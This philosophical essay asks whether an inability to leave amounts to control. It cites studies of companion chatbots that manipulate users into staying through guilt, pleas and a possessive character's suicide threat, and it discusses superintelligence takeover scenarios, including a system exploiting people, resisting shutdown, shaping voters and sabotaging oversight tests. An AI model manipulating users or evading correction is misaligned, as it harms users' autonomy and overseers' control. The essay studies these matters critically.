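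The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used what the researchers counted as emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or writing as though the user needed permission to leave. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, had none. Including it lowers the overall figure to 31 per cent.

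To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, other people read a short exchange ending with one of the replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

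| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed, in seconds | Inclination to give up the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| A promise of "one more thing" before they go | 98 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that they are leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| A plea not to leave | 42 | 70 |

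Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one did, with no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. Of the people who kept typing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. The reply that promised one more thing kept people longest, apparently by making them curious. People who read that reply rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one but were no more inclined to give up the app. This poses a difficulty for a test like Christman's, since people can recognize a trick and not mind it much.

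The effect is also small. On average, people stayed at most about 80 seconds longer. They were talking to a companion they had just met, in a study that paid them to take part and told them when to say goodbye. Ending a chat is also different from giving up an app. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers intended these replies or the replies emerged from the models' training. The answer matters for control, because a company that has never noticed the replies isn't yet using them to steer anybody, even if it could remove them.

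Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Six of the relationships had ended by the time of the interviews, but some participants had found it hard to leave. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man who wanted to quit the app Kindroid went back because the characters seemed so lifelike. Another woman, whose relationship did end, tried to break up with a character that had become possessive and received a message threatening suicide if she left. Another user had created that character, basing it on a figure from a book, so the company may not have designed the threat.

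Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, found designs that serve the company at the user's expense in all five companion apps they audited. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, for example, the app shows an invitation to talk to similar characters. The audit didn't measure how many people the apps keep from leaving.

Many people who use companion chatbots later stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots entirely. The true share could be higher or lower, because nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent three weeks either chatting daily with a companion or playing word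 games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

These apps try to change people's minds about leaving, but there is little evidence so far that they stop many people from going. A few people could still find it very hard to leave without this showing in the averages, and a company could gain the most from those people.

### A happy resident who may not go

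British judges have decided the reverse case, in which someone can't leave but seems happy to stay. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to deprive people of their liberty only on certain grounds, by a lawful procedure and with a right to challenge it in court. In *P v Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three disabled adults who lacked the legal capacity to decide where to live. One of them, a young woman known as MIG, lived with a foster mother she was devoted to and went to college during the day. She had never tried to leave home alone and showed no wish to, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had tried.

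The court held, by four votes to three, that this arrangement deprived MIG of her liberty. Under what became known as the *acid test*, it was enough that she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Her contentment made no difference because, as Lady Hale put it, "a gilded cage is still a cage". The exit test's second claim is that whoever cannot leave is controlled. The acid test is narrower because it also requires supervision, so a citizen whom no other country will admit would not meet it.

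After the ruling, authorities in England and Wales came to treat about 400,000 people a year as deprived of their liberty, according to New Law Journal. The ruling required a judge or an independent assessor to check that each placement was safe, justified and in the person's interests. In Northern Ireland, the health minister later proposed a new code of practice, under which people without legal capacity could consent to their confinement by expressing positive wishes and feelings about it. University Hospital Southampton's *Deprivation of liberty safeguards* explains that the aim was to focus scarce resources on patients who might need protection urgently.

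The region's Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether the minister could lawfully do this. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices unanimously said that he could, and overruled *Cheshire West*. They held that no single factor decides whether someone has lost her liberty. Judges must look at her whole situation, including how normal her home is, why the restrictions exist and whether she objects to them. They also criticised the acid test for ignoring limits that come from a person's own condition, much as Hayek had said that a climber stuck in a crevasse is not unfree.

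The Supreme Court held that someone without legal capacity can still give valid consent if she understands her living arrangements well enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with them, but that nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about what she feels. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, notes that nobody can appeal against the ruling to the European Court of Human Rights, because it didn't decide any individual's rights.

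The justices had a point about MIG, a young woman who loves her foster mother. It is odd to put her in the same legal category as a prisoner, and the old test gave her own view of her life no weight. But the people who care for someone like her also shape how she feels. In passages reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the justices acknowledged that care plans can include sedatives, physical restraints and electronic monitoring, which carers may overuse or abuse. They also admitted that it can be hard to tell whether a disabled person agrees to such measures. A sedated resident may look contented, and one who has never lived anywhere else has little to compare her home with. Letting her spend a few weeks somewhere different might reveal more than asking her whether she is happy.

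The ruling settles what legally counts as a deprivation of liberty, but it does not change the foster mother's control over whether MIG goes out. The old test required someone from outside to review a home like MIG's however happy she seemed, whereas the new one may not require this if the people responsible for her care conclude that she is happy there.

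## What leaving could mean if a superintelligence shaped every environment

An outsider could review a home like MIG's because her foster mother controlled only that home. If a superintelligence shaped every environment, it would also have shaped the reviewer's training and working life, and any other home where MIG might spend a few weeks for comparison.

In this scenario, one superintelligence sets the conditions in every place where people can live, work or play. It doesn't have to give orders, and the people may be healthy, rich and free to travel. No AI system today sets the conditions of life in even one town, and companies and governments still decide where AI systems run. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many such scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. Machines that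 outdid people at every task wouldn't be enough to bring this scenario about. Dozens of them might exist under different owners, so one would also have to gain authority everywhere.

If a superintelligence shaped every environment, "leaving" could still mean several things. People might move among places the system maintains, switch to a rival system, live somewhere it leaves alone, or act together to end its rule. They might also ask it to follow the decisions they would have made without its influence. These options differ in whether they amount to full exit, whether people could recognise them and take them without losing too much, and whether the wish to take them would be people's own.

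### A ticket to another island

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of friends large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians set up one colony, and supporters of unregulated business set up another. Some dieters set up a third, where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A central authority called UniGov stops the colonies from invading or polluting one another, and from broadcasting to neighbours who don't want to listen.

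UniGov also guarantees that people can move. Alexander's example is a girl in the Christian colony who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can ask for a free ticket at the nearest UniGov embassy and fly to a colony that suits her the next day. If anyone tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov burns the city. Every child must also take a class from a UniGov representative about the other colonies and how to reach them. The class would deal with much of Okin's worry about girls who don't know they may leave.

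The girl escapes her elders but doesn't fully exit, because UniGov sets conditions both where she leaves and where she arrives. It rules the capital, which takes anyone who has nowhere particular to go, and it supplies the ships for founding new colonies. Alexander's story still has a barbaric world outside the Archipelago, but if a superintelligence took UniGov's place and shaped every environment, there would be nothing outside.

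A resident's freedom to move between colonies is still valuable. Alexander expects factory owners to start allowing unions once their workers can leave for a communally owned factory nearby. The possibility of leaving puts pressure on the people who run the colonies, but not on UniGov, whose taxes and pollution limits apply in every colony.

A free ticket also wouldn't cover most of what people lose by leaving. The resident who would lose 40 by leaving the owner's town would save at most the 10 that he loses in moving. Alexander also doubts that many people would go. Americans can already choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He thinks online communities come closer to his archipelago, since people can change those without moving house. A superintelligence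 might do better than either by finding people a place that their friends would like too.

People would know about the other colonies because UniGov had taught them, which is a weakness if they want to be rid of UniGov. UniGov decides what counts as the "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" that Alexander says the class gives children, and a colony may shut out every other source. He also imagines that nearly everyone is extremely patriotic about the Archipelago. They may have good reason to be, but people who had learned about the world from UniGov would find it hard to tell whether they were loyal because of what it had done or because of what it had taught them.

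### Going over to a rival

A second superintelligence, independent of the first, would let people leave the first one's environments entirely. Competition between the two might also make both treat people better. This case relaxes the supposition that a single superintelligence shapes every environment.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) works out when people's ability to leave would restrain a superintelligence. The superintelligence in the paper cares nothing for people and is too strong for any government to punish. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. It could buy the zinc, but taking it is cheaper. It can *steal*, taking everything, or *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals, people permanently move part of their production to a rival that takes less.

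Let S be what the system gets in the period when it steals, T what it gets in each period if it skims, and s what it gets in each period after people have fled. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the system values a unit of zinc next period compared with a unit now, so a patient system has a δ close to 1. Skimming for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later period. The system therefore does at least as well by skimming if

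$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to Thompson's condition:

$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T$$

With invented values of 100 for S, 40 for T and 10 for s, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 2/3. A system that steals gains an extra 60 at once but gets 30 less in every later period. When δ is exactly 2/3, skimming and stealing are each worth 120.

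Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to keep AI systems from seeking power by making them short-sighted, because a powerful system that cared only about today would have no reason not to steal.

The condition also depends on how many people would leave. If fewer left, so that s was 25, δ would have to be at least 0.8. If so few left that s reached 40, the system would lose nothing later by stealing now, and no δ below 1 would be high enough. Alexander's rooted Americans are therefore a problem for Thompson's argument too.

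Thompson recognises that exit fails if the systems collude or if one is far stronger than the others. If two systems agreed on how much to take, people would gain little by moving between them, just as a company gains little by moving between countries with the same minimum tax. People might not be able to tell whether a rival is real, because a single system could run both territories and present them as competitors. Thompson's result for this case depends on his assumption that people can flee, but it's unclear why a system that can take all the zinc couldn't stop them at the border.

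People's wish to leave might not be their own, because each system would have a reason to influence it, one to keep them and the other to attract them. They would at least hear about each system's faults from the other, which UniGov's pupils could not count on. But they would be choosing between two systems that were both far more persuasive than any human.

### If the system needs nothing from people

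Thompson then supposes that people are trapped with one system and have no rival to run to. It can still choose between taking everything and taking a share, which he now calls taxing. If it takes everything, people see little point in making more zinc, so its later takings fall to s as before. Comparing the two streams gives

$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T$$

The condition is the same, and with the same numbers δ must again be at least 2/3. The only difference is whether the system's takings fall because people have taken their production elsewhere or because they have stopped producing. In both cases, the prospect of losing human output restrains the system.

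A rival might still make people better off. Thompson takes T as given, but a system with competitors would presumably have to keep T low, while a monopolist could raise it to whatever level brought in the most over time.

This kind of restraint is also compatible with nearly complete control. Thompson says his argument would still apply if the system enslaved people. A patient owner would provide food, health care and education if they made the slaves more productive. The condition limits how much the system takes from people, but not how much of their lives it directs.

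Nesov raises a more basic difficulty in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no practical use for people, and he sees some comfort in this. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them, and a system that had no use for people would have no such reason to treat them badly. But it might still want the land and sunlight people use. If it could take everything without losing anything later, s would be no lower than T, and Thompson's condition would fail for every δ below 1.

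The difficulty affects even a system that needs people now. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance each year of finding a way to do without them. Next year's human output is then worth at most 0.6 times as much to it as this year's, however patient it is, and that is below the required 2/3.

Thompson replies with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. A superintelligence might make zinc better than people do and still leave it to them, to save its computing power for harder problems. This argument works only if the superintelligence couldn't make more zinc than the people did by using their land and energy to run simple machines.

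He also considers a self-sufficient system that harms people only as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that they might bribe it to stop. It's hard to see what they could offer a system that needed nothing from them. He also suggests that people could produce only enough for themselves until the system paid them in advance, but this kind of strike would have no force against a system that didn't need their work.

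Nesov argues that the system might still care about people slightly and could look after them with very few of its resources. He compares this to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if they could keep it alive safely and with trivial effort. One commenter called this balance very fragile, because people would die out if the system valued them a little less than other uses of the same resources. Nesov accepts in his replies that his argument depends on this minimal care. If he's right, a threat to leave would not influence such a system. People could still protect themselves by actually leaving, but only if a rival had some reason to take them in.

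### A place left alone

Perhaps the superintelligence could set aside a region and not manage it. Beran proposed something similar for people who reject every state, but this region would have to be free from the influence of something far more capable than a state.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* contains two places that look like reserves. The novel's World State breeds people in bottles, teaches them in their sleep to like their place in life, and gives them a drug when they feel unhappy. One of the two places is a set of islands where the state sends people who don't fit in. Mustapha Mond, one of the state's ten Controllers, tells two such men that an island is where they will meet the most interesting people in the world. He once had to choose between an island and a career in government himself. The other is the Reservation in New Mexico, which the World State thought too poor to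 be worth civilising. An electric fence surrounds it, and people born there are supposed to die there.

Both places are within the World State's reach. Mond decides who goes to the islands, and exile suits him because it removes troublemakers, as it suited the Latin American rulers Hirschman described. John, a young man from the Reservation whom Londoners call the Savage, asks to go to an island with his friends. Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment of having John in London. John moves to an abandoned lighthouse in Surrey instead, but sightseers come by helicopter to watch him whip himself, and he eventually hangs himself.

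In his 1946 foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that if he rewrote the book, he would give the Savage a third alternative to the utopia and the primitive life, a community of exiles and refugees living inside the Reservation. That would be a much better outside option than the lighthouse. But the World State would still control the Reservation's fence, and it could presumably close the community whenever it liked.

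A superintelligence might be more trustworthy than Mond, but it would have a reason to manage at least one thing in the reserve. If people there were left alone, they might one day build a second superintelligence that threatened everyone outside. Allowing this would be an enormous risk. To prevent it, the system would have to set a condition inside the reserve and watch the inhabitants closely enough to enforce it. So a reserve would probably offer something close to full exit at best. One fixed prohibition would leave people free to decide almost everything else, provided the system used what it saw only to enforce that prohibition.

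Bearing the losses from leaving could be harder. Someone who left would give up whatever the system had been providing, perhaps including cures for diseases that would kill her in the reserve. The better the system made life outside the reserve, the more she would lose by going in, as with the library in the owner's town. The system could reduce the loss by sending medicine into the reserve, but people there would then depend on it.

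It would also be hard to recognise an unmanaged place. A valley the system leaves alone might look the same to its residents as one where it secretly arranges the weather, the harvests and the rumours. They would have to trust what the system told them, or their own ability to detect interference by something far more capable than they are.

The wish to leave is a problem both for people raised inside the system and for those born outside it. Most of Huxley's Londoners would be horrified to live in the Reservation because the World State has trained them to be, and only people whose training has partly failed are interesting enough for the islands. Children born in the reserve would not have chosen to live there. Giving each of them one of Alexander's free tickets would be fair to them, but someone would also have to come in and tell them what the system could offer.

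### Ending the arrangement together

People who couldn't leave individually might keep the power to shut the system down or remove it from its position. If they used it successfully, everyone would be free of the system at once, which would be full exit without anyone having to relocate.

This would be a strange kind of exit, though, because people could only leave together. It reverses Cohen's locked room, where any one person could leave but not everyone could. Someone who wanted to be free of the system would have to persuade most of the others, and if she succeeded, people who were happy under it would lose it.

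Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a careful version of the arrangement, in which a superintelligence has a limited mandate, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and human institutions decide everything else. These institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve its role, and they have to renew it periodically. Even assuming that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, Rost thinks people's power over it would weaken badly if the gap in ability were large enough.

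Rost compares overseeing a superintelligence to overseeing a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor in public and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that under a superintelligence they would all weaken together, because each requires overseers to judge the system's performance for themselves. If they couldn't do that, they wouldn't know what to ask, whether the answers were any good, or when to dismiss the system.

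A legal right to dissolve the system's role would not be enough either, since people would also need the practical ability to do it. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictator, an official who held emergency powers for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, who shared his idea of honour and could have punished him for staying on.

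A superintelligence that could resist being shut down might accept it because of its values. It might also reason that accepting correction was the best way to keep people's trust, a possibility Rost leaves open. In both cases people could end its rule only as long as it let them, which makes it a kind master again. The alternative is a barrier it couldn't get around however clever it was, but Rost notes that nobody has shown how to build one.

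People might also give their power away gradually. A legislature that had seen the system do well at one task would have good reason to hand over another. In a pandemic or a war, the system might exceed its mandate, and if it succeeded, few people would want to punish it. A majority could support each step. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly say that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, which they define as humanity losing its influence over the long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it. By their definition, disempowerment could happen while people remained alive and prosperous. Whether people could safely end the arrangement would depend on whether anyone still knew how to run the hospitals and the power grid.

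One objection is that people can judge experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient doesn't need to understand surgery to notice that she can walk again. Rost takes this seriously, but he replies that people would struggle to work out what would have happened without the system, and that the system could anticipate and shape the measures they used to judge it. His reply is strong for subtle harms, such as a slow change in what people want, but weaker on whether people can still end the arrangement, because they can test that directly. If they ran everything without the system for one month each year, they would keep the necessary skills and get some idea of life without it, although a system trying to stay in place could make the month go badly.

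The system's influence on people's wishes would matter most when they voted on whether to renew its role. A large majority in favour might mean that it had governed well or that it had taught people to prefer being governed, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

### What a person would have decided

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov accepts that a superintelligence could change a person at a fundamental level, so what she asks for while living under one may tell us little about what she wants. To address this, he suggests considering all her *hypothetical histories*, the detailed life stories she might have lived under every possible set of influences.

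Any single history depends partly on luck and on the people she meets. But Nesov points out that the whole collection of histories depends only on her, because it covers every possible influence, not just those that happened to occur. The next step is to discard the histories in which something rewrites her brain or manipulates her. Some of the remaining histories contain no superintelligence or expert swindler, and in others she gradually gets better at thinking by means she can understand. What she decides across the remaining histories counts as her legitimate decision.

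In the notation of the test based on Dennett's definition of control, the collection is in effect *f*, which gives her choice under each set of conditions *c*. Nesov would have the system consult the collection only for conditions that nobody chose in order to steer her.

Nesov concludes from this that the superintelligence could not help her decide. If it gave her advice in a history where she hadn't sought any, the decision would no longer be her own. It would have to work out what she would do by following her reasoning, so her reasoning would still be necessary. One commenter objected that people would defer to the system and let their skills decay. Nesov replied that he was disputing a different claim, that people become unnecessary even for working out what they would decide. The reply is fair, but the commenter's worry remains, because a woman may do very little thinking in her actual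 life even if her hypothetical selves think hard about theirs.

Suppose the system follows the histories to find out whether a woman called Ruth would leave its territory. She leaves in 700 of 1,000 legitimate histories and stays in the rest. Nesov says deciding which histories are legitimate and how to combine them requires interpretation, and he would leave most of this to Ruth's decisions within the histories. That could be circular, because the decisions that count would help determine which decisions count. He hopes the process would reach a stable answer, but he doesn't show that it would, or that there would be only one.

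It is also unclear where her histories should begin. If they begin at her birth, many will be about women with other languages, friends and beliefs, and it's doubtful that their decisions are hers. If they begin when she is thirty, she brings thirty years of the system's influence into each one. This is a serious problem for people who have lived under the system all their lives.

Even if these problems have solutions, Ruth stays where she is. At most, her decision is free of the system's influence, and she still depends on the system to act on the result. She also can't check the calculation, so if she says she wants to leave and the system replies that she would have decided to stay, she can't tell whether it is being honest. It would be safer to let anyone who asks to leave do so, and to use the histories only as evidence that the system had captured people. The histories would then matter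 most for people who never ask to leave.

### One verdict for every world

The table sets out how the five meanings compare.

| What leaving means | Is it full exit? | Could people afford it? | Could they recognise it? | Would the wish be their own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moving among places one system keeps** | No | Mostly, though they may lose friends and work | Yes, if the system teaches them honestly | Hard to say, since the system teaches everyone |
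| **Moving to a rival system** | Yes, if the two are independent | Only if one lets them go and the other takes them | Not easily, since a rival may be a branch of the same system | Two systems would compete to shape it |
| **Living in an unmanaged reserve** | Nearly, if the system enforces only a few fixed limits | Only by giving up most of what the system provides | Not easily, since discreet management looks like none | Doubtful for those raised outside, and those born inside didn't choose |
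| **Ending the arrangement together** | Yes, for everyone at once | Only while people can run things themselves | Yes, if they test their power by using it | Doubtful, since the system may have shaped the voters |
| **Following hypothetical histories** | No, only the decision gets out | Only if the system acts on the result | No, because they can't check the calculation | Yes, if someone can choose the histories fairly |

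A Pullman tenant who moved to Kensington reached a place that the company didn't run, and he could see that he had. None of the five gives people both of these without depending on a condition that the superintelligence might be able to remove.

The fact that nobody could leave may not be enough to make every environment shaped by such a system controlling. That inference relies on the exit test's second claim, and the case of the citizen whom no other country will admit already gives good reason to doubt that claim. A better argument for calling all these environments controlling, however pleasant they are, is the republican one, that a system which can predict people and which nothing outside it restrains has control over them even if it never uses that control. But this argument applies only if the system is unrestrained, and there could still be limits on it in a world without exits.

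A superintelligence could run either of two worlds that nobody can leave. In the first, it enforces bans on war and on building new superintelligences, and people can reliably stop it from doing anything else. In the second, it adjusts each person's job, friends and news every morning until that person does what it wants. People in the second world are under far more control, but the exit test classifies both worlds the same way, whether or not it counts moving to another town as leaving.

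A test that gives the same result everywhere isn't always faulty. If everyone on a ward has measles, an accurate test will be positive for all of them. Rost faces a similar complaint, that rule by a superintelligence would inevitably fail criteria drawn from democratic theory. He answers that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. A defender of the exit test could similarly reply that it distinguishes a park from a prison. But the test depends only on whether people can leave, and if a superintelligence shaped every environment, the answer would be the same in every world while the amount of control still varied.

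The better conclusion is therefore that the exit test no longer distinguishes framing from control in these worlds, and that other tests are needed. Those would also be hard to apply. Republicans measure what a person would lose by leaving, which has no clear value when there is nowhere to go, so they would have to look directly at what keeps the system's power in check. People who rely on a share in control would have to show that this share can last despite the gap in ability that worries Rost. Those who look at the character of the conditions might have to rely on the system's own account of how it would have acted if its wishes had been different.
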